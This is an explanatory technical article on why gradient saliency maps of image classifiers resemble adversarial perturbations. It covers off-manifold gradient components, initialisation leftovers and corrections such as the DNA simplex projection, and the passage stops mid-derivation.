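# Why input-gradient saliency maps look like adversarial noise, and what a model of the input density can do about it

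## What is an input-gradient saliency map, and how is it related to an adversarial perturbation?

An input-gradient saliency map is a picture of how sensitive an image classifier is to each pixel of a particular image. The classifier, usually a neural network, takes in the pixel values and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as "gazelle" or "ostrich". The map shows how fast one of those scores would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. People who build or audit classifiers use these maps to find out which parts of an image a prediction depends on, for example the animal or the grass behind it.

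The saliency map of a network trained in the standard way is often hard to read. Bright specks are scattered across both the object and the background, and the pattern resembles an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to alter a classifier's output. One proposed explanation is that photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and the network's training examples come only from that part. Much of the gradient may then describe sensitivity to changes that never occur in photographs. If so, explaining a prediction would require some model of which inputs are probable. To judge this proposal, we need exact definitions of the map, the perturbation and the geometry that connects them to the data.

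### From a weight vector to a picture

Write an image as a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The simplest classifier is linear. It gives class $c$ the value

$$z_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c ,$$

where $w_c$ holds one weight per input. The number $z_c$ is the logit of the class, the raw value that a classifier computes before it turns its outputs into probabilities. The derivative of $z_c$ with respect to input $x_i$ is the weight $w_{c,i}$, so the gradient is the weight vector itself, and it is the same for every image.

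Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from this linear case when they defined the map for deep networks. A deep network's logit is a highly non-linear function of the image and has no single weight vector. Close to a given image $x$, though, the first-order Taylor expansion supplies one:

$$z_c(x+\delta) \approx z_c(x) + \nabla_x z_c(x)^\top \delta .$$

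The input gradient $\nabla_x z_c(x)$ takes the place of $w_c$, and it differs from image to image. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, using backpropagation as in training.

Sensitivity differs from contribution. In the linear model, input $i$ adds $w_{c,i}x_i$ to the logit, so a black pixel with value 0 adds nothing, yet its gradient can be large. Conversely, a feature can matter a great deal to a decision but have almost no gradient, because the output has levelled off and a slight change in the feature barely affects it.

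There are several ways to turn the gradient vector into a picture. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude of the three. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) instead summed the three magnitudes and capped the values at the 99th percentile, a practice that goes back to *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017). *SmoothGrad* reported that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, so without a cap the map may come out almost entirely black. It also found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright ground and a white ball on a dark ground produce opposite signs. A map therefore usually shows the size of each derivative without its sign, which matters when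 comparing maps with attacks.

### The gradient of what?

Authors disagree about which output to differentiate. A classifier with several classes turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit. In a companion technique, which synthesises an image typical of a class, they had seen that one can raise $p_c$ merely by lowering the logits of the other classes, and they wanted the class in question alone. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey, also take the logit as the function to explain. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) used the log probability. Attackers usually differentiate the training loss, which for an image with true class $y$ is $L = -\log p_y$. A short calculation links all of these:

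$$\nabla_x \log p_c = \nabla_x z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j ,$$

$$\nabla_x L = -\nabla_x \log p_y = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,(\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y) .$$

The loss gradient is therefore the log-probability gradient of the true class with its sign reversed, so the two give the same map when only magnitudes are plotted. The gradient of the probability itself, $p_c \nabla_x \log p_c$, has the same direction as the log-probability gradient but a different length. The logit gradient generally has a different direction. Suppose a network gives an image of a gazelle the probabilities 0.7 for gazelle, 0.2 for impala and 0.1 for goat. The loss gradient is then 0.2 times the impala logit gradient minus the gazelle logit gradient, plus 0.1 times the goat logit gradient minus the gazelle logit gradient. Any term shared by all three logits cancels in these differences, so adding the same non-constant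 function of the image to all three would change every logit map but leave the loss gradient and the predictions unchanged.

With two classes and a single logit $z$ for the positive one, the loss gradient for a positive example is $\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\nabla_x z$, so it differs from the logit gradient only in sign and scale.

### Early maps and the first complaints

Gradient explanations are older than the deep networks that made them popular. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained single predictions by the gradient of the class probability. One of their tests used 16 × 16 pixel images of handwritten twos and eights and a support vector machine, a kind of classifier that compares an input with stored examples. Because that classifier returned only labels, they fitted a smooth estimate of the class probabilities to those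 labels and differentiated the estimate. For many of the twos, the gradient was readable and traced the strokes one would have to add to make an eight. The strokes were fainter on images outside the training set.

Simonyan and colleagues moved to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs. They averaged each map over ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image, so even these first deep-network maps were not quite raw gradients. To test whether the maps located objects, they used each map to start a colour segmentation and entered the resulting boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their network was trained only on image labels and had a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object locations. The gradient evidently carried a good deal of information about where the object was.

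To motivate a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, Smilkov and colleagues reported that raw gradient maps from Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, were typically noisy. The maps' match with the regions a person would pick out was "rough at best". They considered that the specks might accurately show what the network uses, that the gradient might be a poor measure of importance, or that the derivatives might fluctuate at scales too small to mean anything. They also conceded that there was no ground truth for scoring a map, so "noisy" was, and largely remains, a judgement by eye. Bau (2024) argues in *Salience Maps* that when a speckled map has dark pixels between bright ones, it is hard to believe that the dark ones do not matter, since they probably belong to the same shape.

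The observation still held nine years later, when Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) showed a noisy map for an ordinarily trained ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet network, in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it is still uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

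### The attacker's version of the same calculation

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed the problem of finding the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$, measured by Euclidean length, that makes a classifier give $x + r$ a chosen wrong label $l$ while every pixel value stays in its legal range. Using a numerical optimiser, they found such changes for every image they tried. They made AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, label photographs it had recognised correctly as "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 per input on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They called the altered images adversarial examples, a name still in use.

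Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the optimiser with one line of algebra. Let $g = \nabla_x L(x)$. To first order, a change $\delta$ raises the loss by

$$g^\top \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. Each term of the sum can then be treated on its own, and it is largest when $\delta_i$ has the size $\varepsilon$ and the sign of $g_i$. The best change and its predicted effect are

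$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g^\top \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 .$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or one-step sign attack. To make the model predict a chosen wrong label, an attacker takes the gradient of the loss for that label and steps in the opposite direction.

The effect is large because images have so many inputs. Take an image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 150,528 inputs. Let the gradient of some output have magnitude 0.001 at every one of them, and let each input change by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image allows. One input alone shifts the output by about 0.000004. If all the changes follow the signs of the gradient, the shifts add up:

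$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.59 .$$

If each change has a random sign, the shifts mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero, and since the variances of independent terms add, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.0015 .$$

The ratio of the two changes is the square root of the number of inputs, about 388. If the output is a logit and the other logits don't change, an increase of 0.59 multiplies the odds of the class by 1.8, while the random change alters them by roughly 0.15%. With steps of 8/255, which are still hard to notice, the increase is 4.7 and the odds grow by a factor of more than a hundred. Real gradients have unequal entries, and the general ratio is $\lVert g \rVert_1 / \lVert g \rVert_2$, which equals the square root of $n$ only when all magnitudes are the same. In the example, the saliency map would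 be a uniform grey, but the attack would still work.

Experiments show the same gap between the effects of chosen and random changes. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average distortion of 0.058 to make a small two-hidden-layer network misclassify every training image. Random Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network.

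The attack is even closer to the map if the attacker may choose any $\delta$ whose Euclidean length is at most $\varepsilon$. The best choice is then $\varepsilon g / \lVert g \rVert_2$, which is the gradient rescaled. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as the fast gradient $L_2$ method. Baehrens and colleagues had in effect already described this problem when they characterised their normalised explanation as the unit-length step that most increases the probability of a label other than the predicted one, which is the step an attacker looks for.

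Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, related the saliency map to the smallest perturbation that flips a label. If the logits are linear near the image, this perturbation points along $\nabla_x(z_j - z_y)$, the logit gradient of the rival class $j$ minus that of the true class $y$. For two classes, this reduces to the negative of the saliency vector. For more classes, they approximated the direction by dropping the rival's gradient and used $-\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x z_y)$ to attack small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs. Accuracy fell at every step size they tried, so the true class's saliency map alone is enough to cause misclassifications, though less efficiently than the exact direction.

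All of this relies on a linear approximation, which is inexact for real networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed networks along straight lines from an image and found considerably more non-linearity in the sign-attack direction than in random ones. It also found that the attacked image and the original generally lie in different linear pieces of the function. The predicted 0.59 is therefore an estimate that becomes less accurate as the step grows. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

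### Why the noise still needs explaining

The saliency map and the adversarial perturbation are mathematically related almost by definition, because both identify the small input change that moves the output most. *CAMERAS* (2021), which proposes a saliency method, even uses adversarial perturbations to check whether a map has found the right pixels. The relation would hold for any differentiable classifier, including one whose gradients people could easily interpret. If the gradient for "gazelle" were a clean drawing of horns and legs, the Euclidean attack would faintly draw or erase them.

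The formulas above do not imply the second claim, that saliency maps and adversarial perturbations both look like noise. Baehrens and colleagues obtained maps with readable strokes, and Lunk and colleagues show far cleaner maps for networks trained to withstand attacks. Unreadable patterns do not require a deep network either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear two-class classifier, to tell threes from sevens. The sign attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, yet a person could not tell that the attack pattern, which is just the signs of the weights, had anything to do with threes and sevens.

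Some of the resemblance also depends on how the gradient is displayed. A typical saliency map shows the gradient's magnitudes and discards the signs, while the sign attack uses the signs and discards the magnitudes, so neither picture can be reconstructed from the other. The disorder in both pictures comes from the gradient itself. The word "noise" describes only the gradient's appearance, because actual random noise changes the output very little.

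### A curve in the plane

To say that a gradient points away from the data, we need to describe where the data lie. If images had only two pixels, each image would be a point in a plane, and we could suppose that all real images lie on a smooth curve. This curve is the data manifold, a surface of low dimension (here one) inside the space of all possible inputs. At any point on the curve, an image can change slightly and remain realistic only by moving along the tangent line. For a manifold of higher dimension, the tangent line becomes the tangent space, which contains all such directions. In photographs, these might correspond to a slight turn of the head or a shift in the light.

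Any gradient splits into an on-manifold component within the tangent space and an off-manifold component at right angles to it. If the columns of a matrix $T$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the tangent space, projection gives the parts:

$$g_{\text{on}} = T T^\top g, \qquad g_{\text{off}} = g - g_{\text{on}} .$$

Suppose two-pixel images lie on a curve whose tangent direction at some point is $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the classifier's output is $x_1 - x_2$, with gradient $(1, -1)$. The gradient's on-manifold component, along the tangent, is $(0.16, 0.12)$, with length 0.2. Its off-manifold component, perpendicular to the tangent, is $(0.84, -1.12)$, with length 1.4. A step of 0.1 along the curve changes the output by 0.02, while a step of 0.1 straight off the curve changes it by 0.14. A saliency map of the gradient would mark both pixels as equally important, even though 98% of the gradient's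 squared length comes from the off-manifold component, which corresponds to a change that never occurs in the data.

The manifold is an idealisation. Sensor noise pushes every photograph a little in all directions, pixel values come in discrete steps, and nobody knows the manifold's dimension or whether it is the same for gazelles as for street signs. A density $p(x)$ doesn't require an exact surface. It assigns every input a value that is high near the manifold and falls gradually away from it. Theorists use whichever description suits the proof. For example, the theorem of Lunk and colleagues assumes a density that is positive everywhere in the input domain, which rules out an exact manifold.

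The gradient of the log density, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, is called the score and points towards more probable inputs. It is unrelated to the class scores that some authors call logits. Suppose we blur the curve with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the curve is nearly straight and evenly populated at that scale. Then at distance $d$ from the curve, the score points back towards it with length $d/\sigma^2$. At a given distance, the score is therefore longer when the band of realistic images is thinner. A model of the density can recover, at least approximately, which directions lead off the data, without an explicit description of the manifold.

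Researchers have suspected that classifiers fail on improbable inputs for as long as adversarial attacks have been known. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village because they are convincing on natural data but are exposed as fake at points of low probability.

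## Why would training leave the gradient arbitrary in directions the data never take?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to fit the labels of the training images, and the loss depends only on the network's outputs at those images. But the input gradient also has components in directions in which real images do not vary, and these components depend on how the network extrapolates. According to the off-manifold extrapolation hypothesis, the loss does not determine these components, so they are set by incidental details of the training procedure, and they are large enough to account for much of the noise in a saliency map.

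The training loss does not determine the off-manifold component of the gradient. Let $f$ be the trained classifier's output, and let $h$ be any smooth function that equals zero everywhere on the data manifold. Then $f$ and $f + h$ agree on every real image, so they have the same training loss and test accuracy. Their gradients differ by $\nabla h$, which is perpendicular to the manifold because $h$ does not change along it, so the on-manifold component is the same for both. If the images fill a flat subspace, we can choose $h(x) = a^\top x$ for any vector $a$ perpendicular to that subspace. Adding $h$ then changes the saliency map by $a$ without changing the output on any real image.

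*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains several models with mutually perpendicular input gradients, in the hope that each will rely on different features. Because training leaves the gradient arbitrary in directions off the manifold, without a further constraint these models could make identical predictions on every natural input and differ only off the manifold. The method therefore penalises the distance between each gradient and its projection onto an estimate of the manifold.

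The idea first arose in work on adversarial attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi credit Tanay and Griffin with a 2016 analysis of perturbations perpendicular to the data in linear networks. They also cite 2021 experiments by Shamir and colleagues, in which the decision boundary lay so close to the data manifold that tiny steps off it changed the label. An early statement of the idea for explanations comes from a 2021 genomics workshop paper. *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models* attributed noise in gradients to the network's erratic behaviour where no data constrain it.

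### The linear case

How large the undetermined part becomes depends on the training procedure. For a linear classifier the answer is exact. Suppose all $N$ training images $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$ lie in a subspace through the origin, and the output is $z(x) = w^\top x + b$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w \bar L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\, x^{(i)},$$

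where the number $s_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for image $i$. This is a combination of training images, so it lies in the subspace. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of such a combination, and after $T$ steps

$$w_T = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, x^{(i)}$$

for some numbers $c_i$. The sum has no off-manifold component, so $w_{T,\text{off}} = w_{0,\text{off}}$. Since $w$ is also the input gradient, the gradient's off-manifold component is exactly what the random number generator produced before training began.

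The proof also covers training with small batches or momentum, because both still add up multiples of training images. It does not cover the optimiser Adam, which rescales each coordinate of the update separately, because a rescaled combination of images generally lies outside the subspace. Adam can therefore change $w_{\text{off}}$, but this does not affect any output on the data.

Suppose an image has 1,000 inputs and the data fill a 20-dimensional subspace. Independent initial weights with variance 1/1,000 form a vector of length about 1 in a random direction, so about 2% of its squared length lies within the subspace and 98% outside. Suppose training brings the component within the subspace to a length of 0.5. The component outside, $w_{\text{off}}$, keeps its initial value. The squared length of the gradient is then $0.25 + 0.98 = 1.23$, and about 80% of it comes from $w_{\text{off}}$.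 At a typical pixel, $w_{\text{off}}$ contributes a weight of about 0.031, while the learned component contributes about 0.016. Since $w_{\text{off}}^\top x = 0$ for every image in the subspace, $w_{\text{off}}$ doesn't affect predictions on the data, including new images. An attacker can use it, though, because a step along $w_{\text{off}}$ changes the output about twice as much as the best step of the same length within the subspace.

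### Shrinking the leftover

Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared length of the weights, multiplies every weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Within the subspace, the data counteract the shrinkage. Outside it nothing does, and

$$w_{T,\text{off}} = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\, w_{0,\text{off}} .$$

If $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$, then 37% of the leftover's length remains after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 50,000. If the learned component stays at 0.5, the leftover's share of the squared gradient falls from 80% to 35% and then to about 0.02%. Training for robustness has a similar advantage, because reducing off-manifold sensitivity does not worsen the fit to the data, as *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) points out.

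Training may stop well before weight decay has removed what remains of the initial weights in these directions. In *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026) trained AlexNet on ImageNet for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that started at 0.005 and fell tenfold every ten epochs. They used a momentum of 0.9, which multiplies the effect of each step by roughly ten. With about 5,000 steps per epoch, a weight that the data never affected would keep about a quarter of its initial value.

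Real images also vary a little in almost every direction, so the data do slightly affect most weights. Melamed and colleagues used principal component analysis to rank the directions of CIFAR-10 by how much the images vary along them. Of the 3,072 directions, the first 98 account for 90% of the variance and the first 216 for 95%. The other 2,856 account for the last 5%, and each has on average about 500 times less variance than one of the first 98.

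Training is slow in directions where the data vary little. In a linear model with squared-error loss and uncorrelated, centred inputs, each step multiplies a weight's distance from its best value by $1 - \eta v$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $v$ is the variance of the weight's input. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance practically vanishes within 100 steps if $v = 1$, but 90% of it remains after 10,000 steps if $v = 0.0001$. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) derives the update for the logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes, and finds terms that likewise scale with the data's average offset and spread in the off-manifold directions. With enough training, these weights would fit any predictive patterns in the small variations. A saliency map from a network trained for a limited time can therefore mix leftover initialisation with weak,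 partly learned patterns.

### One hidden layer

Melamed and colleagues extended the linear argument to a network with one layer of $m$ hidden neurons,

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i^\top x) .$$

Neuron $i$ is a ReLU, which outputs $w_i^\top x$ when that value is positive and zero otherwise. The initial first-layer weights are Gaussian with variance $1/n$. Each output weight $u_i$ is randomly set to $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and stays fixed, while gradient descent on the logistic loss changes the vectors $w_i$. The data lie in a linear subspace of the $n$-dimensional input space, with $\ell$ dimensions perpendicular to it. The proof requires no other assumption about the number or arrangement of the training examples.

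The update to $w_i$ is again a combination of training images, namely those that activate the neuron, so $w_{i,\text{off}}$ keeps its initial value. At an image in the subspace, the off-manifold component of the input gradient is the sum of $u_i w_{i,\text{off}}$ over the active neurons. Which neurons are active depends only on the on-manifold weights. With $k$ active neurons, the sum therefore consists of $k$ independent random vectors, each with expected squared length $\ell/(mn)$. The theorem turns this average into a guarantee. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the initial weights,

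$$\lVert g_{\text{off}} \rVert \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,n}} .$$

With 1,000 input dimensions, 980 directions perpendicular to the data and half the neurons active, the perpendicular part of the gradient typically has length 0.70 and is guaranteed to have length at least 0.49. More examples from the same subspace would not lower this bound.

The same work's upper bound on the off-manifold gradient is proportional to the standard deviation of the initial weights, so smaller initial weights should leave a smaller gradient. Melamed and colleagues tested a consequence of this on three-layer networks, using points on a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space and MNIST digits reduced to 32 principal components. As they shrank the initial first-layer weights, it took larger perturbations perpendicular to the data to change the labels of 200 randomly chosen points, but the perturbations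 needed within the data subspace stayed almost the same size. The data had not changed, so the initial weights must have caused the off-manifold sensitivity. However, both datasets lay in an exact subspace by construction, and photographs do not.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example nearby, because the gradient may change before the label does. Melamed and colleagues proved separately that such examples exist, and that a single direction yields one for every image in the subspace. This second theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 n)$. For inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images and a 216-dimensional data subspace, that allows at most eight hidden neurons. They regard this condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and the gradient bound does not require it.

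### Does the leftover survive long training?

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the leftover has no influence once training converges. A network that labels every training image correctly can keep lowering the logistic loss by enlarging its weights. The learned part then grows without limit while the leftover keeps its length, so the leftover's share of the total tends to zero. A 2020 theorem of Lyu and Li implies that the direction of the whole weight vector approaches one in which each first-layer weight vector is a combination of training images.

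That limit is remote, as the linear example shows. The learned component would have to grow from 0.5 to about 9.9 before the leftover made up only 1% of the squared gradient. If the least confidently classified image started with an output of 5, its output would be nearly 100 by then. The derivative of the loss, which drives any further growth, would be around $10^{-43}$. Melamed and colleagues note that training effectively stops once the outputs are moderately large. Haldar and colleagues accept that initialisation matters in practice, where training is always finite, but deny that it is the main cause of off-manifold attacks.

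In Haldar and colleagues' account, the network learns the off-manifold weights from the data. They assume that images form clusters, each lying in its own shifted copy of a low-dimensional subspace. Images in the same cluster don't vary along the direction of the shift, but the shift differs between clusters and so helps predict the class. Training therefore assigns weight to it whatever the initial values were. These weights add the same constant for every image in a cluster, and Haldar and colleagues call them "volatile biases". In their simulations, smaller initial weights or weight decay made the networks only slightly more robust.

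If they are right, part of the off-manifold gradient reflects a real difference between groups of images and so is not arbitrary. The groups differ along a direction in which no single image can move and stay realistic.

Some of their experiments widened the gap between the number of inputs and the number of directions in which images vary. In one, they added a plain grey border, which carries no information, around MNIST digits. As the border widened, the Euclidean length of the attack needed to mislead a convolutional network fell and then levelled off. They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side. The networks were more vulnerable at higher resolution, although the estimated local dimension of the data hardly changed. The second result is harder to interpret because the attack could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, and the combined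 effect of such changes grows with the number of pixels anyway.

### DNA sequences, where some forbidden directions are known

Nobody can list the off-manifold directions of photographs, but for DNA some of these directions follow from how the sequence is encoded, as Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) observed in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*. Each position in a sequence becomes four numbers, one for each of the bases A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the base that is present and 0 for the others. The four numbers always sum to 1, so they lie on a simplex, a flat three-dimensional figure in four-dimensional space. Changing the sequence can never raise all four numbers together, but the gradient still includes the network's response to such an increase.

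The unit vector perpendicular to the simplex is $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$. To remove the gradient's component along it, one subtracts the mean of the four derivatives at each position $l$:

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a} - \tfrac14 \sum_{b} G_{l,b} .$$

If the derivatives at some position are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, every base appears to raise the output, which makes no sense when exactly one base must be present. Subtracting the mean of 0.6 gives corrected values of 0.3, −0.1, −0.2 and 0. About 91% of the original gradient's squared length was off the simplex. The correction preserves the differences between bases, which estimate the effect of replacing one base with another.

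The linear proof needs a small amendment here, because the simplex does not pass through the origin. Gradient descent in a linear model changes the mean of the four weights at every position by the same amount, because each position contains exactly one base. The differences in mean between positions therefore keep their initial values, and in an uncorrected map they appear as random variation along the sequence.

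Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences, each 200 bases long, in which they had planted known motifs, short patterns to which proteins bind. They could therefore check saliency maps against the correct answer, which is impossible for photographs. They trained each network design 50 times from different initial weights. The correction consistently brought saliency maps closer to the planted motifs and did the same for three other gradient-based methods. Larger initial weights led to larger off-simplex gradients, as expected if those gradients are left over from initialization.

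In the artificial data, Majdandzic and colleagues found that the gradient made an angle of more than 30° with the simplex at about 20–40% of positions, more than 45° at 10–20%, and more than 60° at 5–15%. They concluded that the learned function largely aligns with the simplex. But a uniformly random vector in four dimensions would exceed those angles 39%, 18% and 6% of the time. Training seems to have aligned the gradient with the simplex only a little better than chance, perhaps because most positions are background with little to learn.

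Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge several of the correction's limits. Many of the large angles occur at positions with small gradients, where removing the off-simplex component makes little noticeable difference. The 2021 workshop paper called the improvement small but significant, while the 2023 article called it substantial. The correction also removes only one direction in four at each position. Even the remaining component is partly extrapolation, because real sequences occupy only the corners of the simplex and a derivative describes a slight move away from a corner. In silico mutagenesis, which replaces one base with another and runs the network again, avoids both problems.

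### Retraining the same network

If random choices in training determine much of a saliency map, retraining should change the map but leave the network's accuracy about the same. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a small version of a standard image network, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The copies' accuracies ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%. For each image, they computed the mean and standard deviation of the 30 logit gradients at each pixel, then divided the length of the vector of means by the length of the vector of standard deviations.

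This signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59. At that value, only about a quarter of the squared length of one network's gradient is common to all the networks, and the rest is specific to the training run. Two other architectures gave 0.59 and 0.44, and ratios on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.44 to 0.56. For some images, a single network's map and the mean map highlighted areas that hardly overlapped.

Averaging the gradients of independently trained networks divides the noise by the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks raise the ratio about 5.5 times, to roughly 3.2. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the image, reduces this kind of noise much less. Applied on top of integrated gradients, another attribution method, it gave a ratio of 0.68 for ResNet18 on Imagenette, so a map can look smoother and still depend heavily on the training run.

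The linear example, with a learned component of 0.5 and a leftover of 0.99, would give a ratio of about 0.5, which is close to these measurements. Its parameters were chosen for illustration, so the match is weak evidence. Networks that start from identical weights provide a sharper test, because in the linear model they share the same leftover and should produce nearly identical maps. When Woerl and colleagues ran this experiment, the ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. Random choices during training, such as the order of the images, therefore produce large differences even when the initial weights are the same, so a frozen leftover cannot be the whole explanation.

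Tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, also count against the simplest version of the hypothesis. The freezing argument applies most directly to a single-layer linear network, but the noise was weakest in linear networks with one or two layers. It was much stronger in networks with ReLU or max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. It also increased with depth and decreased with width. Woerl and colleagues suggest that non-linear networks either amplify small numerical differences or converge to different solutions.

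Neither possibility rules out extrapolation as the source of the noise, because the order of the training images can also influence directions that the loss does not constrain. The signal-to-noise ratio cannot show whether extrapolation is the source, because it combines on-manifold and off-manifold variation. Two networks with the same accuracy may also differ because they rely on different real features of the class.

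### From flat subspaces to deep image networks

Part of the linear argument holds in every layer of a deep network. A gradient step on one example changes a layer's weight matrix by a multiple of $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ is the vector of inputs to the layer and $\delta$ holds the error signals of its neurons. Over training, each row therefore changes by a combination of inputs the layer has received. Kang and colleagues concluded that a network's response to activity outside the usual range reflects its random initial structure.

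They checked this on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds. For each layer they computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to that layer's activations. Over 100 epochs, the Jacobian came to align with the main directions in which the activations varied, but the alignment was far from complete. Capturing most of the Jacobian took substantially more principal components than capturing most of the activations, and directions with little activity carried a disproportionate share of the Jacobian. These results support the mechanism, but they don't measure the noise in a pixel map because the derivatives are with respect to hidden activations.

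In a convolutional network, training can change the first-layer filters in every direction, so no direction stays exactly frozen at its initial value. The first-layer filters in that CIFAR-10 network cover 5 × 5 pixels in three colours, which makes 75 weights each, and the network applies each filter across the whole of every image. Small patches of photographs vary in all 75 directions, although much less in finely alternating patterns than in smooth ones. The initialisation therefore persists mainly in directions where patches vary little.

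Curvature also weakens the proof. Haldar and colleagues estimated the local dimension of CIFAR-10 at 9, 28 or 32, depending on the method, whereas capturing 95% of the variance takes 216 principal components. On a curved manifold, a direction perpendicular to the data at one image can be one in which the data ordinarily vary at another, and the network applies the same weights to both images. In a linear model, training leaves the weights unchanged only in directions perpendicular to all the training images, and there are far fewer of these than the local dimension would suggest. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023), which builds on the subspace theorem to explain text networks, warns that principal component analysis may mistake off-manifold directions for on-manifold ones when the manifold is curved. Melamed and colleagues leave extending their theorem to curved manifolds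 as an open problem.

The argument about adding a function $h$ that vanishes on the data doesn't require a flat data manifold or a particular architecture, so it also applies to deep image networks. It implies that accuracy on real images cannot determine the gradient's off-manifold component, but it doesn't give that component's size. Measuring the size requires comparing a trained network's gradients with an estimate of the tangent space, as *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) does.

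## How much of a real network's gradient points away from the data?

In the ordinarily trained image networks for which averages are available, roughly 90% or more of the gradient's squared length lies off the estimated data manifold. This figure alone does not show that the gradient favors off-manifold directions. A random vector would have at least as large a share off the manifold, because nearly all directions in image space lead away from the data.

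### Projecting the gradient

To estimate the tangent space, researchers use an autoencoder or a generator. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a code of $k$ numbers, and the decoder $G$ turns the code $z$ back into an image. A generator works like a decoder on its own and turns random codes into images. As the code varies, the output moves over a surface of at most $k$ dimensions, which serves as the estimate of the data manifold. A slight change to one number in the code moves the image along one column of the Jacobian $J = \partial G/\partial z$, and the $k$ columns together span the estimated tangent space. With $T T^\top$ again the projection onto the tangent space, the on-manifold share of a gradient $g$ is

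$$s = \frac{\lVert T T^\top g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert} .$$

The ratio $s$ is the length of the gradient's on-manifold component divided by the length of the whole gradient. By Pythagoras's theorem, the on-manifold component accounts for $s^2$ of the squared length and the off-manifold component for $1 - s^2$, so a ratio of 0.3 means that only 9% of the squared length is on the manifold.

If the hypothesis were false and gradients mostly followed the data, $s$ would be close to 1. It can be exactly 1 for functions that depend on an input only through the nearest point on the manifold. *The Manifold-Index Model* (2026) analyses such functions. Their gradients lie entirely in the tangent space at that point, even for inputs off the manifold.

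At the other extreme is a vector that has nothing to do with the data. Choose perpendicular axes for the $n$-dimensional image space so that the first $k$ span the tangent space. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, $1/n$. The first $k$ therefore add up to $k/n$ on average:

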